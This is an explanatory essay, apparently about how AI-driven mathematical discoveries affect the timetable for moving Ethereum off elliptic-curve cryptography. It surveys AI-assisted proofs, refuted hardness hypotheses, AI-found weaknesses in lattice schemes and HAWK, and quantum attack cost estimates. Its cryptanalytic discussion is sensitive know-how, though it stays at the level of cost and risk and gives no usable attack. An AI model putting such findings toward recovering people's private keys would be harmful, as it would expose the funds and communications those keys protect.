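Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 up to 100, but only 168 up to 1,000. The prime number theorem gives an estimate of how many lie below any given number. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that amounts to a strict limit on how far the estimate can be from the true count. Most mathematicians came to believe it, but nobody could prove it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution.

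On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. According to his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with a simpler case, then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Because an expert chose the direction, the result is evidence of what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together.

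Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. A group of independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checkers and confirmed the result the next day. There is no readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

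None of this gives anyone a way to recover a private key. An attacker needs a procedure that turns a public key into a private one, whereas Alpöge and Claude proved a statement about primes that computer scientists had assumed for decades. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller designed a quick test of whether a number is prime and showed that it never gives a wrong answer if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's archive also includes a generalized form. Removing Miller's condition would strengthen the test's theoretical guarantee, but the program would run exactly as before. An attacker could likewise have run any other algorithm that depends on the hypothesis without waiting for a proof.

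In the 1930s, Helmut Hasse proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for elliptic curves. This result limits how many points a curve can have. Cryptographers knew the result when they chose their curves half a century later, and the exact number of points on secp256k1 is public. Knowing that number doesn't reveal which multiple of G a given public key is.

The proof could still contain ideas that are useful elsewhere, but that is hard to judge while nobody can read it. For now it is evidence about AI's general mathematical ability. It also confirmed what most mathematicians already thought, whereas breaking elliptic curves would prove most cryptographers wrong.

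### Two problems that experts thought were hard

A closer analogy comes from two problems taught in computer science courses. One is 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and sweeps through the rest, from both ends towards the middle, looking for two that cancel it. That makes n sweeps of up to n steps each, so the total number of steps grows as n².

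The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of places in a network of n places, given the length of each direct connection. The textbook method checks, for each place, whether stopping there shortens any of the roughly n² routes, which takes about n³ steps.

Researchers had worked on both problems for decades without lowering either exponent. Their best algorithms reduced the running time only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. They eventually hypothesized that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2 for 3SUM, or below 3 for APSP, by any fixed amount. They then used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too, by showing that a faster algorithm for any of them would also speed up 3SUM or APSP.

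In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a note he had written about two years earlier on why he believed such conjectures. His main reason for 3SUM was that many people had tried to beat n² and failed, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. He had a better reason to believe that P does not equal NP, the field's most famous conjecture. A fast algorithm for one key problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others, which seems too good to be true. He wished 3SUM had a similar theorem to support it.

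No one has proved that the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves is hard for classical computers, either. Cryptographers trust it mainly because able people have tried and failed to solve it quickly, so what happened to 3SUM is relevant.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. They credit Claude with discovering the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had been using an internal research model to study open problems in the theory of cryptography, including some proposed constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The employee asked the model to verify and improve these constructions, none of which Ethereum uses. Instead, the model found an algorithm that solves the related problem faster than the hypotheses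 allowed. It wrote 16 million tokens (word fragments) in the session without any human input.

Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two researchers in September. They simplified it, strengthened it, and worked out further consequences. Claude then verified the main results in Lean.

The algorithm builds on earlier human work at every stage. Known conversions turn both 3SUM and APSP into the problem of finding triangles in a certain kind of network. That problem amounts to multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one when only some entries of the answer matter. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply such tables by repeatedly splitting the job into smaller ones, but it calculates every entry. Claude's algorithm splits the job the same way and skips every smaller job that would contribute only to unwanted entries. This would save too little work with most multiplication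 methods, but it works here because of special properties of an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 and Coppersmith used.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading experts, had tried similar approaches without success, using a different and better-known identity. The ingredients were more than forty years old, and the two had come close to the right combination. Their field had failed for decades partly because nobody had developed this idea far enough, but it had taken that failure as evidence that no such algorithm existed.

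### A theorem, a refuted belief and a usable method

The new exponents hardly change the cost of solving either problem. For a list of a million numbers, the textbook method for 3SUM takes about n² = 10^12 steps, or a trillion. With the new exponent the figure is

(10^6)^1.9992 = 10^11.9952 ≈ 989 billion,

a saving of about 1%. For APSP with a million places, the saving is about 0.7%. To halve the number of steps for 3SUM, the list would have to contain 2^1250 numbers, and writing that figure out takes 377 digits.

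These calculations also ignore constant factors, which multiply an algorithm's work by the same amount whatever the size of its input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call theirs "enormous", so the textbook method would still be faster on any list that fits in a computer.

Proving a theorem, refuting a belief that a problem is hard and finding a method fast enough to matter are therefore separate achievements. Alpöge and Claude proved a theorem, and the 3SUM result refuted a belief about hardness, but neither made anyone's computations faster in practice. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on nobody having a usable method of attack, so a refutation as slight as the one for 3SUM would not break it. If someone reduced the exponent of the best general attack on a 256-bit curve by the same proportion, security would fall from 128 bits to about 127.95, and the imaginary machine that needed ten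 trillion years to find a key would finish about 3.5% sooner.

Such a refutation would still be bad news, because cryptographers would lose their reason to think that the next improvement must also be small. Gasarch's reaction to the 3SUM result shows how quickly confidence can disappear. He suggested a replacement conjecture, that no algorithm will achieve an exponent below 1.5, and joked that it would last until AI reached 1.499999. On a million numbers, an exponent of 1.5 means a billion steps instead of a trillion, so the new conjecture allows for a thousandfold improvement, when the known improvement was 1%.

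A usable method can also arrive without any such warning. SIKE, a post-quantum scheme based on a different problem about elliptic curves, had reached the fourth round of the US government's selection process when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022 without using AI. Their program recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE and its predecessor had been studied for about a decade. Ethereum's curves have been studied for longer and don't share the weakness, but the case shows that a single result can break a scheme that experts had taken seriously.

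A more drastic refutation, concerning 3-SAT, came later in October. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a long list of simple conditions all hold. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed must grow as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms might lower c, but never to zero.

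OpenAI announced an algorithm that does just that, with a proof in Lean, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had discovered. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the time in OpenAI's version grows roughly as

2^(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed positive c, but it shrinks very slowly. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, a problem with 65,536 variables has log n = 16 and log log n = 4, so the fraction is 4/4 and the formula gives 2^n, the same as trying every combination. The exponent doesn't fall to half of n until the problem has 2^256 variables. In theory, the result is a far larger change than the one to 3SUM, but it doesn't provide a practical method either.

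Unlike the Riemann proof, this one had simpler, readable versions within days, posted separately by the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali.

### How much decades of failure are worth

Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, has made the strongest case for a break with the past. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Gasarch's old note supports him. It listed four beliefs about hardness, and within a month AI refuted all but the belief that P does not equal NP. Gasarch wrote the list before anyone knew the outcome, so it is a fairer test than a list of AI's successes, although he might not have published it if the beliefs had survived.

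Neither of them was writing about elliptic curves. People at Ethereum have made that connection. Ishtiaque reported Buterin's warning within a week of the OpenAI release, though that doesn't prove the release prompted it. In EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*, Drake, who gave the more specific forecast of an attack in 2027 or 2028, singles out networks that rely on algebraic systems. Elliptic curves are such a system, because points on them can be added. The 3SUM result also used an algebraic technique, but the resemblance is loose because the two problems are quite different.

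The long resistance of elliptic curves to attack is evidence on the other side. Victor Miller, who proposed them for cryptography in 1985 independently of Neal Koblitz, argued that they were very unlikely to allow anything like the best attacks on older systems, which break numbers down into small primes. For well-chosen curves like secp256k1, no published attack on ordinary computers has since proved him wrong, which is why a 256-bit curve can be as secure as a 3,000-bit key in an older system. More recently, Blockworks' *Can blockchains save the internet?* reports that some mathematicians doubt AI will soon find a fast way to factor large numbers. The difficulty of factoring protects other systems, but it has a similar history of failed attacks.

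People have also had a stronger incentive to break the curves than to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM. Beating n² would have won a researcher fame in one academic field, whereas anyone who could compute discrete logarithms on secp256k1 could take billions of dollars from accounts with exposed public keys. Nobody is known to have done so, which is good evidence that no thief has had a usable method so far.

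Forty years of failure show that the problem is hard for people working at human speed, but they are weaker evidence about what AI will find. A model that can pursue one idea for 16 million tokens may succeed where people gave up. The 3SUM algorithm is a reason for caution about relying on past failures, because its ingredients were old and experts had already tried something close to it.

Experts have also had mixed success judging which problems are different. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why their method doesn't extend to a stronger relative of the exponential-time hypothesis, and suggested that refuting this stronger hypothesis might take other techniques. They were right that it took other techniques, but the refutation came within the same month.

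Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, which means there were more than 3,700 of them, and that none of the results brings P versus NP any closer. Nothing suggests that the discrete logarithm problem is typical of OpenAI's list, so the success rate can't be treated as the chance that AI will break a scheme protecting hundreds of billions of dollars, though a one in ten chance of that would be alarming. Most successes on the discrete logarithm problem would also fall short of a break, because an attacker needs a method that works at 256 bits on real machines.

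The October results therefore weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it. But they aren't enough to estimate the danger to secp256k1 or BLS12-381. Results on cryptographic schemes themselves are better evidence of that danger.

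## Has AI weakened any cryptography now in use?

AI has found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December. The companies made their discoveries separately. Neither has named an algorithm or described a method, so readers can't tell how serious the weaknesses are or whether Ethereum relies on the affected algorithms. The statement came twelve days after the foundation's post, so the post could not have relied on it.

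Around the same time, researchers published new results about elliptic curves and lattices, the latter being the mathematical objects behind some newer cryptography. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) warns that people have been confusing the lattice results with the undisclosed weaknesses, which are separate discoveries. None of the new elliptic-curve or lattice results gives anyone a practical attack on keys in use.

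### How much work an attack has to save

A new attack can be an important discovery and still leave every key safe. In 2011, cryptographers found a way to recover a key for AES-128, a cipher that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, in about 2^126 operations instead of 2^128. Specialists may call that a break because it is faster than trying every key, but it makes no practical difference.

Drake has suggested a rough scale for judging attacks on elliptic curves, which EconoTimes reported on 2 December. The last column of this table shows how long each amount of work would take an imaginary computer that performs 10^15 operations a second:

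| Security level | Drake's estimate | Time at 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | Roughly the strength of current curves | About 10^16 years |
| 100 bits | Still beyond the reach of any state | About 40 million years |
| 80 bits | Possibly within a state's reach | About 38 years |
| 60 bits | Within reach of a large cluster of graphics processors | About 19 minutes |

At 80 bits, for instance, the attack takes 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, operations. A computer doing 10^15 operations per second would need 1.2 billion seconds, or 38 years. A state with a thousand of these computers could split the work and finish in two weeks.

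Bitcoin mining shows how much computation money can buy. In 2025 miners' machines computed about 10^21 hashes a second, enough to compute 2^80 hashes in 20 minutes. Mining chips can only compute hashes, so nobody could use them to attack elliptic curves, but a state could pay for chips designed to do so.

Removing 20 bits of security from a curve means an attack needs about a million times less computation. A curve could therefore lose a quarter of its 128 bits without anyone being able to steal the funds it protects, then become easy to break after losing another quarter. A report that somebody has "weakened" a curve means little unless it includes the number of bits lost.

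Drake counts an attack as a break only if it recovers a private key quickly, for example within a week, on existing hardware such as a large cluster of graphics processors. The imaginary computer performs about 2^69 operations in a week, so an attack would have to remove almost 60 bits of security to meet that definition.

### What was public before the foundation's post

On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its solutions to hundreds of open problems, Drake wrote that it was now reasonable to prepare for ECDSA to break before a quantum computer arrives, "in the worst case in months not years". He urged the blockchain industry to start planning for what he called bunker mode, and recommended moving assets to fresh addresses, where a hash still hides the public key. In *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, Torpey (2026) reports that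 the head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase called the idea "the very definition of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

Drake was making a forecast and had no attack to show. The Coinbase cryptographer could fairly object that faster algorithms for other problems had not made any key easier to recover. But that doesn't rule out a later attack, and Drake was asking people to prepare for a worst case.

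Anthropic privately shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, a week before the foundation's post. Anthropic and OpenAI found their undisclosed weaknesses "in recent months" and are deliberately withholding the exact dates, so some of those discoveries may also predate the post. Basis Desk's account of the post mentions neither the lattice results nor the undisclosed weaknesses, and its examples are about software bugs and pure mathematics.

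### A reported advance on elliptic curves

On 24 November, the day after the foundation's post, a paper with a new algorithm for discrete logarithms appeared in the preprint archive of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. The algorithm is deterministic (it makes no random choices) and runs in subexponential time. Satoru Kanno (菅野), chief technology officer of GMO Connect, discusses the paper for Japanese readers in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?").

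This is probably the finding that EconoTimes describes as a subexponential approach to the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The subject, date and type of claim all fit, but EconoTimes doesn't identify the paper or its authors. It also doesn't credit AI with the discovery and groups it with "other theoretical work". The result may therefore have nothing to do with AI, although it matters for Ethereum whoever found it.

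For now the method seems to matter only in theory. The chief technology officer of Ledger, a company that makes devices for storing private keys, said that it poses no immediate threat to wallets. According to EconoTimes, this is because existing computers are not powerful enough to use it against them. Ledger has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, but the judgment is plausible, because "subexponential" describes how the computation needed for an attack grows as keys get longer, not how much is needed for a key of a particular length.

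The best general attack on an n-bit curve takes about 2^(n/2) operations, so its exponent is always half the key length. The exponent of a subexponential attack grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack took 2^(10√n) operations:

| Key length | Best general attack | Invented subexponential attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 2^128 | 2^160 |
| 400 bits | 2^200 | 2^200 |
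| 1,024 bits | 2^512 | 2^320 |

The invented attack would be much faster than existing attacks on very long keys, but useless against the 256-bit keys people use. If the 10 in its formula were a 5, it would take only 2^80 operations at 256 bits, which Drake thinks a state might manage. Both versions are subexponential. To judge whether Ethereum's keys are at risk, a reader needs to know how many operations an attack would take at 256 bits, which can't be worked out from descriptions like "subexponential" or "no immediate threat".

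If the claim is correct and covers curves like secp256k1, it is more relevant to Ethereum than the 3SUM result was. It would undermine the long-standing belief that no general attack of this type on well-chosen curves is possible with ordinary computers. The foundation could cite it as a further reason to stop using elliptic curves, but not as a reason for its announcement, which came a day earlier.

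### Anthropic's papers on lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem to be hard even for quantum computers. NIST has therefore based several of its post-quantum standards on them, including ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, so an effective attack on it would affect a great many people. Ethereum's accounts and validators don't rely on ML-KEM.

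On 30 November, EconoTimes reported that the applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had seen a significant result that Anthropic planned to publish. Kobeissi said the result did not concern RSA, an older scheme that protects much of the internet and depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Anthropic published its lattice papers later that day. They probably contain the result he had seen, though EconoTimes doesn't confirm it.

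The papers' most prominent claim concerns a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, whose regular patterns make cryptography more efficient. Cryptographers had thought that the time needed to solve these problems grew exponentially with their size. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), Anthropic's algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly. CIRG's members are outside cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier.

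Ignoring smaller factors, the running time grows as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n measures the size of the lattice's structured parts. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is 256, so log n is 8 in base 2. The multiple makes an enormous difference. If it were 1, the running time would be 256^8, or 2^64, which looks dangerously low. If it were 20, to take an arbitrary number, the running time would be 256^160, or 2^1280.

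CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it would take. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks on the same standards need much less computation, though still far more than is practical, so an attacker would have no reason to use the new one, and it currently removes no bits of security from the standards.

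That is what EconoTimes meant by its headline that Anthropic's papers found a quantum speedup only beyond practical key sizes. On 2 December, EconoTimes also referred to an "unverified" account of Anthropic research that moved some structured lattice schemes from exponential to quasi-polynomial complexity. The description matches the algorithm that Anthropic had published two days before and CIRG had already assessed, so there is no good reason to count it as a second discovery.

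CIRG does mention one separate result in a footnote. Researchers had recently used OpenAI's October refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis to find attacks on structured lattices that run in "slightly subexponential" time on ordinary computers. CIRG doesn't name the researchers or suggest that the attacks are practical.

Anthropic said the papers' results have no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack in the near future, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards in use. Drake thinks the selection of those standards might have gone differently if the result had come out earlier. He argues that cryptanalysts have tended, over time, to reduce the constants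 that affect how much computation an attack needs. The multiple of log n is one such constant, but it would have to fall a long way before the attack threatened the standards in use.

Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, advised users of the standards to do nothing for now. He thinks they are more likely to lose their data through a mistake while hurriedly replacing keys than through the new attack. CIRG recommended continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work.

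Anthropic also reported that it found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured schemes are secure. It wants AI companies to report routinely what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they put in. A similar report on secp256k1 would be valuable to Ethereum, because cryptographers could then consider a serious AI attempt alongside forty years of failed human ones.

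### The undisclosed weaknesses

The first official statement on the undisclosed weaknesses was issued jointly on 2 December by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three US bodies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

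The NSA was more insistent in an advisory telling owners of national security systems, which handle the government's classified information, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The agency described the discoveries as a threat alongside quantum computing and said adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Ethereum's signatures don't encrypt anything, so nobody can steal ether by saving encrypted messages, but the blockchain keeps every exposed public key, which a future attacker could use.

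In the accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency doesn't say anyone has broken or weakened these methods, and that none had been approved for national security systems. The government also had other reasons to hurry. In June, well before these announcements, President Trump had signed an order with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for protecting the most important systems against quantum computers.

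Eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's warning the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". He suggested that "post-AI", the label Ethereum's developers had been using, might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

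On 3 December, British cybersecurity officials confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use, but saw "no immediate threat". The chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre spoke to The Register, whose report Tsai quotes. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported the same day that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The two reports are compatible, since a discovery can weaken a scheme without making it practical to break.

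NIST also published a statement on 3 December, saying that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards. Soghoian noticed that NIST's confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice papers, which left open whether the undisclosed discoveries affected the new standards too.

Anthropic and OpenAI answered that question two days later, writing that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They also confirmed that these were the discoveries the government had announced. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting code won't remove them.

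The companies added that the weaknesses "have always existed". Strictly speaking, then, AI has shown that the affected cryptography was weaker than people thought, rather than weakening it. Somebody else could have discovered the weaknesses earlier and kept quiet about them. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA did, but he has no evidence and says only people with access to classified information could know.

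There are good reasons to believe that the weaknesses are real. Two competing companies reported finding them separately, and officials in two countries confirmed a discovery affecting cryptography in use. The companies had also expected to take several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Such a change is expensive and disruptive, so it is more persuasive than a press release.

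Judging the severity of the weaknesses is much harder. CIRG could estimate the cost of the lattice attack because Anthropic gave its members the papers. Outsiders can't do the same for the undisclosed findings because the cryptographers who know about them are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. Kobeissi had already complained of a gap in access to advanced AI research, according to EconoTimes. The companies may be prudent to restrict access to the findings, but the public therefore has no number to place on Drake's scale.

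The official reassurances that there is "no immediate and widespread threat" are less comforting for Ethereum than for most systems that use the same kinds of cryptography. An attack that removed 28 bits from a 128-bit scheme would fit that description, because it would be a historic discovery but no immediate threat to anybody. An attack that cost a government $100 million per key might also fit, since it would be far too expensive to use against ordinary people's web traffic, but it would be affordable against a key that controlled billions of dollars of stablecoins. Drake makes a similar point when he says that some blockchains could be exposed while much of the internet remains untouched.

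The foundation may know more than it has published. Drake said around the end of November that it had set up a team to study attacks on elliptic curves and given the team access to undisclosed advanced AI models. The foundation's 6 December warning about the curve BN254 is much more specific than the joint statement, but readers can't infer from it which algorithms Anthropic and OpenAI had in mind, because neither company mentioned BN254 or any other curve.

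If BLS12-381 is within a state's reach, as Buterin has said it may be, the curve would be near 80 bits on Drake's scale. But that figure is based on rumours and can't replace a published estimate of the computation an attack would require.

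## Why might AI leave less time than quantum hardware?

As far as anyone has reported, nobody can yet recover an Ethereum private key from a public one. The case for hurrying because of AI therefore depends on what might happen over the next few years. Basis Desk gives the foundation's conclusion but little of its reasoning, which seems to go like this:

1. With AI's help, someone may soon find a fast way to compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers.
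2. A quantum computer that can do the same will probably come later, and developers will see it coming.
3. A mathematical method could appear without warning, would run on existing machines and could spread like any other information.
4. Replacing Ethereum's cryptography takes years, so developers can't wait for proof that an attack exists.

If all this is true, developers should set their pace based on the chance of an AI discovery, even if a quantum computer is the more likely threat in the long run.

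The claim about AI is the least certain, and it is harder to check than the claims about quantum computers. The October results are reason to take the possibility seriously, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate how likely it is.

### How far away is a quantum computer?

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so error-prone that engineers have to combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. To estimate the computing resources needed to break a key, researchers count both physical and logical qubits. They also count Toffoli gates, a basic operation on three qubits, because these take up most of the running time.

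In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer could recover a key on secp256k1 with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On superconducting hardware like Google's, either option would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The first would take 23 minutes and the second 18, or about half as long if the attacker did part of the calculation in advance.

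Other kinds of hardware might need far fewer qubits. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) put the requirement at about 29,600 qubits and an hour. Most of these researchers work for Alice & Bob, which is developing this type of qubit, and they assume that one of the two main kinds of error practically never happens. Even the much smaller calculation they propose as a first milestone would need qubits that avoid this error for about two months, which they acknowledge is far beyond anything measured so far.

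The website Live in the Future reports a still lower figure of 10,000 qubits, from a team at Caltech, UC Berkeley and the company Oratomic. Their qubits are single atoms, which take 100 to 1,000 times longer per operation than superconducting circuits. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect the first machines of this type to threaten only keys that have been public for a long time.

Existing machines are much smaller. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, lists the leading ones as of June:

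| | Needed to break a 256-bit key | Hardware in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting physical qubits | Fewer than 500,000 | 1,121 (IBM's Condor) |
| Atomic physical qubits | As few as 10,000 | 1,180 (Atom Computing) |
| Logical qubits | 1,200 to 1,450 | Up to 96 (Harvard, MIT and QuEra) |

In November, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) still put current devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits.

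The gap for atoms is less than a factor of nine, but the qubits also have to be reliable. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recent design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates. Multiplying the two gives about 57 billion opportunities for an error, and a single error can spoil the result, so the error rate has to be well below one in 57 billion. A count of logical qubits doesn't show how close they are to that rate.

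Another public measure is the largest key broken on a quantum computer. According to AAP's *Project Eleven Awards 1 BTC Q-Day Prize for Largest Quantum Attack*, a company press release, Steve Tippeconnic broke a 6-bit key in September 2025 and Lelli broke a 15-bit key in April 2026. A 15-bit key has only 32,767 possible values, so a laptop could try them all in a moment.

Developers might not see quantum computers progress steadily from breaking 15-bit keys to breaking 256-bit ones. Shor's algorithm needs only about 64 times as much work for a 256-bit key as for a 64-bit one. Once engineers have a machine that can break a 64-bit key, they might not need long to build one that can break a 256-bit key.

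The machine needed also keeps getting smaller. *Quantum Horizon* gives a 2017 estimate of 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates. The design that Guang and colleagues start from needs almost 6,000 times fewer gates, entirely because of better algorithms rather than better hardware. They also show that an attacker could run 102 shorter calculations instead, which would need only about 1,250 logical qubits and 12 million gates per calculation but almost nine times as much work in total.

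Developers can therefore watch quantum computers grow without knowing exactly how large one must be to break Ethereum's cryptography. A government might also build such a machine in secret. Still, the machines of 2026 are far too small, and closing the gap will take years of engineering that is hard to hide. The claim that developers will have some warning seems right, although the warning may be shorter than qubit counts suggest.

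### What would a mathematical discovery need?

Nobody can draw a similar chart for mathematics. Hutchison (2026), in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, notes that OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about 41 days. The long record of failed attempts at both problems gave little indication of when they would be solved.

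A case from July is closer to what worries Ethereum's developers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model worked on it largely alone for about 60 hours and used around $100,000 of computing time. For the smallest test version, the finding cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

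HAWK's failure shows that a cryptographic scheme can break with little warning. A week before the model started, a chart of the best attacks on HAWK would have shown no sign of trouble. The failure doesn't make a break of secp256k1 likely, because HAWK was much newer than elliptic-curve cryptography and wasn't yet protecting anyone's money.

People inside AI companies may know more than outsiders about whether AI could break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including discrete logarithms. Chen reportedly feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The instruction may make a discovery at OpenAI less likely, but it doesn't bind anyone else, and it leaves outsiders with even less evidence.

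Existing hardware would be enough for an attack only if the new method weakened Ethereum's curves drastically. On Drake's scale, a state might be able to use a method that left the curves with 80 bits of security, but a thief with rented processors could not. Anyone could copy such a method, but few could afford to run it unless it reduced security to about 60 bits.

A drastic mathematical break might leave less time because the machines needed to exploit it would already be in data centres around the world. A quantum computer would at first belong to one of a few companies or governments, and anyone else would have to build or rent one.

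### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organization is moving quickly enough. Let X be how long its data must stay secret, Y how long it needs to replace its cryptography, and Z how long until an attacker can break the old system. There is a problem if

X + Y > Z.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years and needs 5 years to change its encryption. Suppose also that a quantum computer able to break the old encryption arrives in 12 years. The last records encrypted the old way must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who saved copies can read them from year 12.

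Signatures are different because they have nothing to keep secret. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, makes this distinction. Nothing can stop someone from decrypting messages they have already collected, whereas a hard fork and new keys can at least partly repair the damage from forged signatures. Once an account has moved to a new scheme and rejects the old one, an attacker gains nothing by recovering its old key. X therefore drops out for signatures, leaving a problem if

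Y > Z.

When the foundation published PQAI #0, its December 2029 target for finishing the migration was about three years away. It had assumed that a quantum computer could break keys in 2030 at the earliest, so the migration time (Y) was slightly shorter than the time until keys could be broken (Z). If somebody finds a mathematical attack in 2027 or 2028, Z is at most about two years and the migration will finish too late.

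Y is easy to underestimate because it lasts until owners have moved their accounts, which may be long after developers activate the necessary hard fork. Z is easy to overestimate because somebody may have an attack long before the public hears of it. Repairs after a theft would be messy, as the forum post acknowledges, because people would have to work out which transactions were forged and agree on what to reverse.

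The rule also supports the claim that developers can't wait. If they start only when they learn of an attack, Z is already zero.

### How a small risk can set the pace

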